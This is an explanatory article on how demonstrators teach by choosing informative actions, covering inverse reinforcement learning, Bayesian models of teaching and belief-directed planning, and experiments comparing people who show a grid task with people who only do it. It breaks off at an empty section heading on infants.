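# Showing a Task versus Doing It: Demonstrations Chosen to Teach

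## Performing a task and teaching it by demonstration

Teaching by demonstration means performing a task in front of learners so that they learn how to do it or what it is for. Parents teach children to tie their shoes this way. Engineers also train robots this way, often because performing a job is easier than programming it. Psychologists and computer scientists both study how such lessons work, using much of the same mathematics. Both compare how someone performs a task when only the result matters with how the same person performs it when an observer is supposed to learn from it.

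*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes *doing* a task from *showing* it to a learner, using the example of a cook preparing chicken. When simply making dinner, the cook works as efficiently as they can while keeping the raw meat away from other food. In front of a complete beginner, the same cook might wash their hands thoroughly and in full view after handling the meat, so that the beginner can work out that raw chicken must not touch anything else.

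Performing a task in front of a learner is not always teaching. Young chimpanzees can take up to four years to learn nut-cracking from adults, who rarely correct or encourage them. Gärdenfors (2017), in *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching*, contrasts such cases with human teachers, who make sure the learner is attending, intend the learner to perceive the right actions in the right order, and slow down or exaggerate some movements. He uses "demonstration" only for this deliberate kind. Machine learning researchers use the word more broadly, for any sequence of states and actions that a learner watches in order to learn something, whether or not the performer had the learner in mind. A *pedagogical demonstration* is one that the performer chose at least partly for what it would make the learner believe.

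### Tasks, rewards and imperfect experts

Saying which actions a teacher should choose requires a precise description of the task. In a small game from Ho and colleagues, for example, a player moves about a grid of coloured tiles. White tiles are worth 0 points, and the yellow tile is worth 10 points and ends the game. Orange, purple and cyan tiles may each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), and their appearance doesn't show which.

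A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, describes such a task with five parts. The states are the tiles on which the player can stand, and the actions are up, down, left and right. The transition function gives the next state after each action, or the probabilities of several next states if chance plays a part. The *reward function* $R$ specifies how good each state is. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so with $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points collected on the third move are worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$. The reward function defines the task, since changing orange from safe to dangerous changes what the player ought to do even though the grid stays the same.

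A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state; "take the shortest route to yellow" is a simple one. The *action value* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward a player can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing perfectly from then on. Suppose the player is at a fork where one path crosses a single orange tile to the goal and the other goes around it over white tiles. Let $\gamma = 1$, so the length of the path does not matter. If orange is dangerous, crossing is worth $-2 + 10 = 8$ and going around is worth 10. If orange is safe, both are worth 10.

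Real experts make mistakes, and a learner has to allow for them. The usual device is the *Boltzmann policy*, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P_{\text{Doing}}(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\}}$$

The number $\lambda$ is a temperature, although the paper calls it an inverse temperature. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the expert always takes the best action, and as it grows without limit, the expert chooses at random. At the fork, when orange is dangerous and $\lambda = 1$, the expert goes round 88 per cent of the time and crosses 12 per cent of the time. When orange is safe, the expert has no preference and does each half the time.

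*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) runs this reasoning backwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a good policy, whereas IRL starts from observed behaviour and looks for the rewards behind it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the expert's actions as evidence and applied Bayes' rule. In the notation of Ho and colleagues, a learner who watches a demonstration $j$ should divide belief among the candidate reward functions according to the rule

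$$P_{\text{Observing}}(R \mid j) \;\propto\; P(R) \times P_{\text{Doing}}(j \mid R)$$

Here $P(R)$ is the learner's prior belief, and $P_{\text{Doing}}(j \mid R)$ is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the actions in the demonstration. The sign $\propto$ means "in proportion to", so the learner calculates the right-hand side for every candidate and divides each result by the total to make the beliefs add up to one. At the fork, a learner who starts with even odds and sees the expert cross the orange tile should be about 81 per cent sure that orange is safe, because $0.5/(0.5 + 0.12) \approx 0.81$. A learner who sees the expert go round should be only about 64 per cent sure that orange is dangerous, because an expert who knew that orange was safe would still have gone round half the time.

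### Why a good performance can be a poor lesson

Now suppose that the quickest route to the yellow tile runs entirely over white ones. A player who takes it plays perfectly but teaches the watcher almost nothing about the colours. Each of the three colours may be safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible reward functions, and this route is optimal under all eight. The set of reward functions under which a policy or demonstration is optimal is called its *behavioural equivalence class*, and efficient behaviour often leaves that class large.

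Researchers have known of this problem since the early days of the field. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called it degeneracy and dealt with it using rules of thumb that favour the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. Ramachandran and Amir thought the behaviour gave too little information to identify a single reward function, so they compute a probability distribution over reward functions instead. In their example, an expert keeps steering back to one state, from which chance either returns it to the same state or sends it to one of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain this behaviour.

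Watching for longer does not cure the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that even perfect knowledge of an expert's policy leaves the reward function open. They consider an expert who chooses actions in the Boltzmann manner, in an environment the learner fully understands. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the expert's policy and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability of moving to state $s'$, and let the reward depend on the action as well as the state. Then pick any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. The reward function

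$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly the observed policy, whatever $v$ was. A count of unknowns gives the intuition. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, and so $n$ numbers stay free. What the learner cannot separate is the reward an action brings at once from the value of the state to which it leads. Cao and colleagues also show a way out: if the learner can watch experts pursue the same rewards under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, it can usually recover the reward function up to an added constant.

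This problem is less severe in the coloured grid because the learner knows in advance that only eight reward functions are possible. Few tasks outside the laboratory come with such a list. A demonstrator who cannot change the environment can still help by choosing actions that teach the learner, rather than acting as an expert would with no one watching.

Standard IRL assumes that the person demonstrating a task is not trying to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this the *demonstration-by-expert* assumption, under which the human acts optimally in isolation, as if no robot existed. The paper counts the noisy Boltzmann expert as a variation on the same idea, since such an expert makes mistakes but still takes no account of the learner. It gives the example of making a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot watches.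 This is an inefficient way to teach the robot to make coffee, because a smooth performance never shows where the spare supplies are or what to do when someone has left the pot on the heating plate. In one of the paper's simulations, an expert went straight to the most rewarding spot on a map and stayed there, and the watching robot inferred where that spot was but little else about the map.

Teachers also break a more technical assumption. Ramachandran and Amir require the expert's policy to be stationary, meaning it does not change with time or with what has happened earlier. This lets a learner multiply the probabilities of the separate actions. But a player who crosses an orange tile, steps back and crosses it again, in case one crossing was not convincing, chooses each move based on what the watcher has already seen.

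### When the learner has to generalise

A demonstration needs to differ from ordinary performance only if the learner will use the lesson somewhere else. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) explain in *Communication in Action* that if the demonstrator wants to convey nothing beyond the immediate activity, the best strategy is to do it and let the learner copy the exact actions. A learner who will face the same grid from the same starting tile needs only the white route, and a detour over safe orange tiles would waste its time. On a new grid where coloured tiles block every path to the goal, the white route is useless, and the learner needs to know which colours lose it points. The experimenters therefore attached rewards to colours, which can appear anywhere, rather than to particular squares.

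Machine learning has two families of methods that match these two situations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides its subject into behavioural cloning, which replicates the expert's behaviour directly, and methods such as IRL, which look for the objective behind it. Ramachandran and Amir describe the reward function as generally the most succinct and transferable representation of a task, since an agent that knows it can compute a new policy when the environment changes. The ambiguity of efficient behaviour is harmless until the environment changes. Two reward functions in the same equivalence class both make the expert's route optimal, but their optimal routes on the next grid may be quite different.

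Generalisation also separates teaching from *legible motion*, a related idea in robotics: movement that lets a watcher guess the current goal early. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished it from predictable motion, which is what a watcher would expect if they already knew the goal. When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, the predictable movement is the direct reach. The legible movement may swing out to the side, away from the other cup, so that a person nearby can tell sooner which cup the robot is reaching for. Their experiments supported their model's prediction that the two properties can conflict.

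The same thing happens in another task from Ho and colleagues, where a player moves across a grid to a goal up and to the right. Going up first and going right first are equally long routes. But a player heading for a different goal in the lower right corner might also go right first, so going up first reveals the destination earlier.

Legible motion and teaching both depend on a model of what the watcher will infer, so researchers often discuss them together, but they help the watcher at different times. Legible motion helps during the movement, for instance by letting a human partner get out of the way. It no longer helps once the hand has closed on a cup, because every watcher then knows which cup was the goal. Teaching a reward function helps afterwards, when the learner acts alone, possibly in a place the demonstrator has never seen. The two aims can also conflict. A player who wanders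 back and forth between orange and purple tiles hides their destination for a while but leaves the watcher fairly sure that both colours are safe.

### Literal and pragmatic learners

How a learner should interpret a demonstration depends on why the demonstrator acted as they did. A *literal learner*, like the one in the Bayesian formula above, assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. A *pragmatic learner* assumes that the demonstrator is showing the task and has chosen actions based on what a literal learner would conclude from them.

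The term comes from the study of language, where pragmatics deals with what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Ho, Cushman and colleagues use the example of a friend who says "I ate some of the pizza". The sentence is literally true even if the friend ate all of it, but the listener concludes that some is left, because otherwise the friend would have said "all". Actions have no dictionary meanings to support such inferences, so the researchers define an action's literal meaning as what an observer would infer about the goals of someone who is simply doing the task.

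*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a simple example. A robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes that the person is merely walking and would be equally likely to use either if the grass were allowed. If it starts with even odds and the person makes no mistakes, it should put the probability that the grass is forbidden at two thirds. A pragmatic robot, which the paper calls a pedagogic robot, assumes that the person is teaching and would always have walked on the grass if it were allowed. It should therefore be certain that the grass is forbidden.

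The pragmatic robot's extra confidence is justified only if the person is actually teaching. If the person was just on their way somewhere, the robot has inferred far too much from the choice of pavement. A literal robot has the opposite problem when it watches a real teacher, because it infers too little from the demonstration.

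## How a demonstrator who is teaching chooses actions

To choose a good demonstration, a teacher has to predict what the learner will conclude from it. Psychologists first modeled these predictions mathematically for a simpler kind of teaching, in which the teacher picks examples of a concept. Later models apply the same idea to sequences of actions.

### Choosing examples of a concept

Ho and colleagues explain the idea with the concept "even numbers". A teacher could offer the examples 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Someone drawing at random from a finite list of even numbers, with repeats allowed, would be equally likely to draw either set. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably think the concept is "the number 2". Suppose the learner is deciding between that concept and "even numbers up to 1,000", and believes the examples are random draws from the right one. Three 2s are certain under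 the first concept and have a one in 125 million chance under the second. The set 2, 18, 202 is impossible under the first concept, so the learner can rule it out.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, gave a general rule for such choices:

$$P_{\text{Teacher}}(d \mid h) \;\propto\; P_{\text{Learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

Here $h$ is the concept and $d$ is a set of examples. The right-hand side is the learner's belief in the correct concept after seeing the examples, raised to the power $\alpha$, which sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At $\alpha = 0$ the teacher picks at random among sets of examples that fit the concept. At $\alpha = 1$ the teacher is twice as likely to choose a set that leaves the learner twice as confident in the correct concept. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the teacher uses only the best set.

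Always using the best set works only if the teacher knows exactly which concepts the learner is considering and how plausible the learner finds each one. Shafto and colleagues consider a softer choice more robust because a teacher may misjudge the learner. They set $\alpha$ to 1 in all their results.

The learner in Shafto and colleagues' model knows that a helpful teacher chose the examples. This makes the problem circular, because the teacher has to predict the learner and the learner has to predict the teacher. One way to solve it is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what the learner would conclude and then what a teacher expecting those conclusions would choose, and repeat until nothing changes. In their "rectangle game", a teacher marks two points inside a rectangle that the learner cannot see and has to draw. The calculation leads to a teacher who usually marks opposite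 corners and a learner who draws a tight rectangle around the two points. The equations can have several solutions, and the starting assumption about the teacher determines which one the calculation reaches. Shafto and colleagues add that people might make the same choices without running through these rounds in their heads.

### From examples to trajectories

In their 2016 paper, Ho and colleagues replaced the examples with trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, and replaced the concept with a reward function. They also stopped the circular reasoning after one round, so their teacher plans for a literal learner. The calculation has four steps:

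1. Solve the task separately for each candidate reward function, which gives a Boltzmann policy for each. The coloured-tile game has eight candidates.
2. List the trajectories that the demonstrator could perform. The list includes only those with at most $l_{max}$ moves and a probability above $p_{min}$ under at least one of the policies.
3. For each trajectory $j$ on the list, use Bayes' rule to work out the literal learner's belief in each reward function, $P_{\text{Observing}}(R \mid j)$.
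4. Choose a trajectory with a probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the true reward function, raised to the power $\alpha$:

$$P_{\text{Showing}}(j \mid R) \;\propto\; P_{\text{Observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The paper's appendix applies this to a grid with two rows of three squares. The player starts in the middle of one row, and the goals X and Y are at the two ends of the other. Only two-move routes count, so there are two routes to each goal. The outer route to X goes sideways first, away from Y, and then crosses to the other row. The inner route crosses first, landing between the goals, and then goes sideways to X.

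The table uses invented probabilities for a player who is only doing the task. The learner initially considers the goals equally likely. The last two columns show how often a teacher whose goal is X would choose each route.

| Route | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Learner's belief in X | Teacher's choice, α = 1 | Teacher's choice, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
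| Outer route to X | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 48% | 77% |
| Inner route to X | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 42% | 23% |
| Inner route to Y | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 8% | about 0% |
| Outer route to Y | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 2% | about 0% |

A player who is only doing the task has no preference between the two routes to X. The teacher prefers the outer one because a player heading for Y would be less likely to take it by mistake.

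The general proof requires only two conditions. When the goal is X, the outer route to X must be at least as likely as the inner one. When the goal is Y, the inner route to X must be more likely than the outer one, and both must have some chance of occurring. The ratio of "probability if X" to "probability if Y" is then higher for the outer route, so the learner believes more strongly in X after seeing that route. Raising both beliefs to the same positive power $\alpha$ and dividing by the same total preserves their order, so the teacher favours the outer route at every positive $\alpha$.

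The second condition matters because both routes end on X, and the learner sees the player arrive. The outer route is more convincing only because the learner allows for players who walk to the wrong goal by accident. If the learner thought this never happened, either route would make them certain of the goal, and the teacher would have no reason to prefer one. Oddly, the table also shows that the teacher walks to the wrong goal about one time in ten when $\alpha = 1$.

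### Why the model produces detours and loops

Bayes' rule can be written as odds between the true reward function $R$ and a rival $R'$:

$$\frac{P_{\text{Observing}}(R \mid j)}{P_{\text{Observing}}(R' \mid j)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(R')} \prod_t \frac{P_{\text{Doing}}(a_t \mid s_t, R)}{P_{\text{Doing}}(a_t \mid s_t, R')}$$

Each action multiplies the learner's odds between the two reward functions by the ratio of the action's probabilities under them. If an action is equally likely under both, the odds stay the same, even if an efficient player would hardly ever take it. The teacher's choice depends only on the learner's final belief, so wasted moves carry no penalty.

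At the fork described earlier, an expert crosses the orange tile half the time if it is safe and 12 per cent of the time if it is dangerous. One crossing therefore multiplies the odds that orange is safe by about 4.2. If the player can walk back over white tiles, and is equally likely to do so whether orange is safe or dangerous, a learner who started with even odds will be 81 per cent sure that orange is safe after one crossing, 95 per cent sure after two and 99 per cent sure after three. Ho and colleagues' explanation of looping is that a player repeats an informative action when they can get back to it without suggesting anything false.

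The same arithmetic explains why a teacher takes roundabout routes over several colours. Suppose orange, purple and cyan are all safe, and crossing one colour gives no evidence about the others. The learner starts by assigning the true reward function a probability of 12.5 per cent. Crossing orange three times raises this only to 25 per cent, because the learner remains uncertain about the other two colours, whereas crossing each colour once raises it to 53 per cent.

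Danger is harder to demonstrate than safety. Walking around the orange tile multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by only about 1.8, so a teacher would have to avoid it about five times to be as convincing as someone who crosses a safe tile twice.

The 2016 model needs its limits $l_{max}$ and $p_{min}$ because each additional informative loop always raises the learner's belief slightly. When the researchers fitted the model to people's demonstrations, they used maximum lengths of 7 to 11 moves. One referee of the paper by Ho and colleagues asked why $p_{min}$ was necessary, and found it unsatisfactory that the submitted version needed a built-in preference for short sequences to match what people did. Another pointed out that long walks over safe tiles are not inefficient in this game because they earn as many points as short ones, which is a fair objection to treating such detours as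 sacrifices.

The model predicts that showing a task differs from doing it more randomly. A more random player would step on both dangerous and safe tiles more often, whereas a teacher's detours would mostly keep to the safe tiles.

### Planning for the watcher's beliefs

A demonstrator usually wants to complete the task as well as teach it. A parent showing a child how to tie their shoes wants the child to learn, but also wants the shoes tied. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, built a model that includes both aims. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues call the method *belief-directed planning*.

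The method adds the watcher's belief to the state of the task. In the tile game, the state is no longer just the player's position. It also includes the probabilities that a literal learner currently assigns to the eight reward functions. Each move changes the position in the usual way and changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The demonstrator then plans for the reward

$$r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \kappa\,\big[\,b_{t+1}(M) - b_t(M)\,\big]$$

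where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $M$ is the true task and $b_t(M)$ is the literal learner's belief in it at time $t$. (*Communication in Action* writes $\beta$ instead of $\kappa$.) At $\kappa = 0$ the demonstrator is only doing the task.

The number $\kappa$ sets how many points an increase in the learner's belief is worth. Without discounting, the increases at each step add up to the learner's final belief minus the starting belief. A demonstrator with $\kappa = 10$ would therefore give up as many as 10 points to take a learner from complete disbelief to certainty. In the tile game, the learner's belief starts at one in eight, so the whole lesson is worth at most 8.75 points to this demonstrator.

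In an invented example with $\gamma = 0.95$, the yellow tile is worth 10 points and is three moves away by a route that gives the learner no evidence about orange. Orange is safe, and the learner starts with even odds that it is. Before heading for yellow, the player can step onto an orange tile and back. Each detour takes two moves and, as at the fork, multiplies the learner's odds that orange is safe by 4.2. The table shows the total discounted value of each plan, counting both points and belief.

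| Detours over orange | Learner's final belief that orange is safe | Value at κ = 2 | Value at κ = 5 | Value at κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | **9.03** | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| 1 | 81% | 8.76 | **9.68** | 11.22 |
| 2 | 95% | 8.22 | 9.51 | **11.68** |
| 3 | 99% | 7.57 | 8.96 | 11.29 |

With a weight of $\kappa = 2$, the player goes straight to yellow. With $\kappa = 5$ they make one detour, and with $\kappa = 10$ they make two. The demonstrator stops making detours even without a limit on length, because each one teaches less than the one before and the delay still loses points. Ho and colleagues used a weight of 10 in their simulations of this kind of game. When they fitted the model to real players, the average weight was 5.31 for people asked to show the task and 2.55 for people asked only to do it.

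### Long demonstrations and chance outcomes

Belief-directed planning can also handle long, repetitive demonstrations. With four possible moves at each step, there are up to 4.2 million sequences of 11 moves and about $10^{15}$ of 25 moves. Some players in the 2016 experiment took more than 25 steps, so the model could not list every alternative. The researchers therefore compared the model with people by how often each took a given action on a given tile, ignoring the order of the actions.

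A belief-directed plan preserves the order of actions without listing sequences, because it specifies what to do for each combination of the player's position and the learner's belief. A player standing next to an orange tile can step onto it while the learner is unsure and walk away once the learner is convinced. This behavior follows a fixed rule when the state includes the learner's belief, though it seems inconsistent if you consider only the player's position.

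This kind of planning also works when actions have uncertain results. If chance may put a teacher on a different tile, they cannot commit to a trajectory in advance, but they can plan a response to each possible outcome. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues tested this with green "jumper" tiles, which may carry a player over the next tile. Strong jumpers do this three quarters of the time and weak ones a quarter. A player who lands on a red tile loses 10 points.

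Even a failed jump can teach a learner that the jumpers are strong, provided that the learner considers why the demonstrator tried it. Suppose that an expert who is only doing the task would try to jump over a red tile half the time if the jumpers were strong and a tenth of the time if they were weak. The attempt is then five times as likely with strong jumpers, but once attempted, the jump is three times as likely to land on red with weak ones. After seeing a demonstrator try the jump and land on red, a learner who started with even odds and considers both the attempt and the landing should be about 63 per cent sure that the jumpers are strong. A learner who considers only the landing would be 25 per cent sure. In the simulations, only demonstrators who planned for a learner who considers both took more risky jumps than players who were just doing the task.

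### The cost of computing a plan

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a computer cannot work through every combination of position and belief. Ho and colleagues approximated them with a finite set. With eight reward functions, dividing the probabilities into steps of ten per cent gives 19,448 possible beliefs, and the planner must compute a value for each one on every tile. A fourth colour would double the number of reward functions to sixteen and raise the number of beliefs to about 3.3 million.

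In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues reduced the computation by keeping only beliefs that a learner was likely to reach. They collected these beliefs from simulated players or participants' own demonstrations, replaced any other belief with its nearest neighbour in the collection, and solved the smaller problem exactly. They do not suggest that people plan this way.

The difficulty extends beyond the tile game. *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) defines a general class of problems in which an agent's reward depends on what it assumes an observer believes. The paper proves that these problems are PSPACE-complete when the observer uses Bayes' rule. They are therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. They are still NP-hard when each action has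 only one possible outcome, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-hard problems.

Existing software for planning under uncertainty is of limited use here. Much of it is designed for agents that are unsure about the world, and relies on a plan's value being a convex, piecewise linear function of the agent's own belief. Ho and colleagues note that this may not hold when the belief is someone else's. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) develops approximate methods with theoretical guarantees, including one that concentrates on the most promising states.

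### When the learner is not the one the teacher expected

These models assume that the demonstrator knows how the learner will interpret each action. Suppose a teacher crosses the orange tile twice, expecting this to leave the learner 95 per cent sure that it is safe, based on a temperature of $\lambda = 1$. If the learner thinks people are much more careless, with $\lambda = 4$, the same crossings leave them only 64 per cent sure. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrators rarely know a learner's beliefs with certainty, and that this uncertainty could change their actions.

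The learner may also miss part of the demonstration. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) extended the framework to observers who see only some of what happens. A robot in their model might choose a path because it passes through the observer's field of view. But the robot still knows exactly what the observer has seen, so the extension removes only part of the assumption.

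A more serious problem is that loops that work well when the learner has two hypotheses can teach the wrong lesson when there is a third. Suppose orange is safe, but the learner in the tile game thinks it equally likely to be dangerous, safe or worth 2 points. At the fork, an expert would cross 12 per cent of the time if orange were dangerous, 50 per cent if it were safe and 88 per cent if it were valuable. After three crossings, the learner's belief that orange is merely safe falls from 33 to 15 per cent, and belief that it is valuable rises to 84 per cent. Crossing once and going round once would be a better demonstration, because it raises belief that orange is merely safe to 54 per cent. When Ho and colleagues gave demonstrations to a standard learning algorithm, they ruled out this mistake by not allowing it to assign positive values to the coloured tiles.

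A learner may also suspect that the demonstrator is wandering at random. Miura and Zilberstein included this possibility in a maze with two goals, A and B. An agent heading for A first moved south, away from both goals, to show that it was not going to B. This detour also made the agent look more random. When the researchers also penalised looking random, the agent made a smaller detour.

The remaining assumption is that the learner is literal. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues allow for further rounds of reasoning but concentrate on the first, partly because earlier models of this kind made good predictions with only a few. In the two-goal grid, the effect of another round depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, a pragmatic learner, who expects to be taught, reaches the same beliefs as the literal one, 0.96 after the outer route and 0.85 after the inner one. At $\alpha = 2$,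 the pragmatic learner's beliefs rise to 0.998 and 0.97. Both routes are then so convincing that the teacher has less reason to exaggerate by taking the outer one. A teacher planning for the literal learner takes it 55 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for one planning for the pragmatic learner.

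## How people change their demonstrations when they teach

To test whether people teach as these models predict, researchers give two groups the same task but give only one group a reason to teach. Ho and colleagues reported two such experiments in their 2016 paper and a third in *Communication in Action*, analysing demonstrations by 197 people in total.

### Routes that give away the goal

One of the 2016 experiments used a grid with three possible goals, each marked by a symbol. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and left out one person with incomplete data. Everyone first searched for the rewarded goal without hints. After that, the researchers told everyone its location in every round. The doing group earned a bonus for each correct goal they reached. The showing group read that a partner who did not know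 the location would see their moves, and that their bonus would depend on how well this partner did.

Two of the goals had a more revealing route, such as going up first when the goal is in the upper right corner and a rival goal is in the lower right. The researchers classified each route by whether its last step entered the goal from the side where the revealing route ends. On average, the showing group entered from that side in 1.82 of 3 rounds (61 per cent) and the doing group in 1.05 (35 per cent). If the instructions made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

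People chose the revealing route in most rounds, even though the partner would see them reach the goal anyway. In about two rounds out of five, they approached from the other side. The model allows for this, because a teacher with $\alpha = 1$ prefers the revealing route only slightly.

For the goal in the lower right corner, the model predicted no difference between the groups, but Ho and colleagues noticed that many people in the showing group zigzagged towards it. They counted the rounds in which a player changed direction more than once and found an average of 0.83 per person in the showing group and 0.26 in the doing group (p = .03). They suggest that zigzagging signals an intention to move directly towards the goal. When the only moves are up, down, left and right, a zigzag is as close as a player can get to a diagonal line. The researchers chose this test after seeing the data, so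 it is weaker evidence than the result for the other two goals. Still, people may have ideas about what looks purposeful that the model leaves out.

### Detours over safe tiles

The coloured-tile game gave people more to teach. Another 60 people took part, and the researchers removed two with missing data, leaving 29 in each group. Before any teaching, everyone took the learner's position by training on all eight reward functions. For each one, they explored a grid with feedback on the points they won or lost, then used what they had learned on a new grid without feedback.

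The researchers then told everyone which colours were safe and had them play one round for each reward function. A point was worth two cents, so reaching the yellow tile earned 20 cents and stepping on a dangerous tile cost four. The showing group earned these points too, but they also read that another person would watch their moves without seeing their score and then play on a different grid. That person's points would count towards the demonstrator's bonus. The researchers ultimately paid everyone in the showing group as if their partner had played perfectly.

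The doing group mostly took efficient routes. The showing group wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met.

| Average in the tile game | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits that were to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
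| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Entropy is zero when a player visits coloured tiles of only one colour, and it rises as the visits spread more evenly across colours. All three differences are statistically significant (p < .01), but the first two are modest. The largest difference is in how often people retraced their steps, which the doing group hardly ever did.

The two groups won about the same number of points (p = .80), which is unsurprising because detours over safe tiles didn't reduce a player's score in this game.

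### Is showing only noisier doing?

Aimless wandering would also lead people to visit more colours and retrace their steps, so in 2016 Ho and colleagues tested whether the showing group was simply less careful about taking the shortest route. They fitted both the ordinary planning model and the teaching model to each group's paths. The ordinary planner did worse on the showing group's paths even when they let it behave more randomly. But the best settings for the teaching model varied widely between reward functions. The value of $\alpha$ that best matched the showing group was 1 for five of them and 5, 10 and 20 for the others, so these fits do not describe one consistent way of teaching.

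*Communication in Action* uses a stricter test, fitting both a task-only planner and a belief-directed planner to each person's data. The task-only planner is the belief-directed planner with the belief part switched off, so the belief-directed planner can never fit worse. The test is therefore whether it fits better by more than its extra parameters would allow by chance.

The test measures this improvement as twice the difference in log-likelihood, where the likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the moves a person made. With three extra numbers for each of 29 people, chance alone should produce an improvement of about 87. The doing group's improvement was 100.8, which is close enough to 87 that the task-only planner remains a good explanation (p = .15). The showing group's improvement was 391.6, and the probability of one that large by chance is less than one in $10^{39}$.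 The paper's supplement uses four extra numbers per person, which would raise the benchmark from 87 to 116 but change neither conclusion.

The task-only planner had settings for random behaviour, so it could have matched the showing group if they had differed only in moving more randomly. In the fitted models, the proportion of completely random moves was 4 per cent for doing and 5 per cent for showing. The showing group had a higher temperature, 0.22 against 0.15, so they may have been a little less precise, but not by enough to explain their detours.

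This analysis used the same 58 people as the 2016 tile experiment. So did the 2018 paper *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, in which Ho and colleagues applied an early version of belief-directed planning to the 2016 data and showed the recorded demonstrations to new observers. *Communication in Action* also reports how observers judged the 464 recordings. All three papers rest on one sample of demonstrators, so they are not three independent confirmations that people teach this way in the tile game.

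### Taking risks to make a point

The jumper-tile experiment in *Communication in Action* had 80 new participants, 39 who did the task and 41 who showed it. Reaching the yellow tile earned 50 points, but teaching meant losing points, because each step took away 1 and landing on a red tile took away 10. The researchers told both groups whether the green jumpers were strong or weak. People in the showing group knew that a partner would watch them and then say whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and that they would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer. Everyone played eight grids twice, once with strong jumpers and once with weak ones.

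An expert tries risky jumps more often when the jumpers are strong because of how points are lost. Suppose a player can jump over a red tile or walk around it, which takes five extra steps. Strong jumpers fail a quarter of the time and lose 2.5 points per attempt on average, so jumping is better than walking. Walking is better for weak jumpers, who fail three quarters of the time and lose an average of 7.5 points per attempt.

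People in the showing group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people in the doing group. Their jumps were also more dangerous, as the odds that a jump could end on a red tile were about 2.7 times as high.

The extra jumps alone would not show that people were thinking about how an observer reads intentions, because even an observer who only counts successes and failures learns more from ten jumps than from two. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who plans for such an observer, which they call "lesioned" because they removed its ability to reason about what the player is trying to do. This teacher also makes extra jumps, but not extra risky ones, since a jump over a white tile teaches this observer just as much without the danger. After comparing people's jumps with the simulations, the researchers concluded that only a teacher planning for an intention-reading observer predicts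 what people did.

They then repeated the model comparison from the tile game. The table gives the results of both experiments. The weights on belief are comparable only within a game, because the two games award different numbers of points.

| Game and group | People | Improvement in fit | Improvement expected by chance | Average weight on belief | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles, doing | 29 | 100.8 | 87 | 2.55 | 4% |
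| Tiles, showing | 29 | 391.6 | 87 | 5.31 | 5% |
| Jumpers, doing | 39 | 174.3 | 117 | 1.49 | 3% |
| Jumpers, showing | 41 | 1,328.2 | 123 | 5.68 | 18% |

In the jumper game, belief-directed planning also fitted the doing group better (p < .0001), although nobody had asked them to teach. One possible reason is the training, in which everyone spent 16 rounds trying out jumpers to see whether they were strong. If someone keeps testing jumpers out of habit or curiosity, their actions will resemble those the model predicts for someone who wants to inform an observer. A good fit therefore does not prove that a person is teaching. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because shuffling the group labels 10,000 times never produced a gap as large as the real one.

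In the last column, the model had to treat 18 per cent of the showing group's moves in the jumper game as random, compared with 3 per cent of the doing group's. This also complicates the claim that showing is not just noise. People who were teaching clearly behaved systematically, but the model cannot explain a good deal of what they did.

### Slowing down and exaggerating for infants

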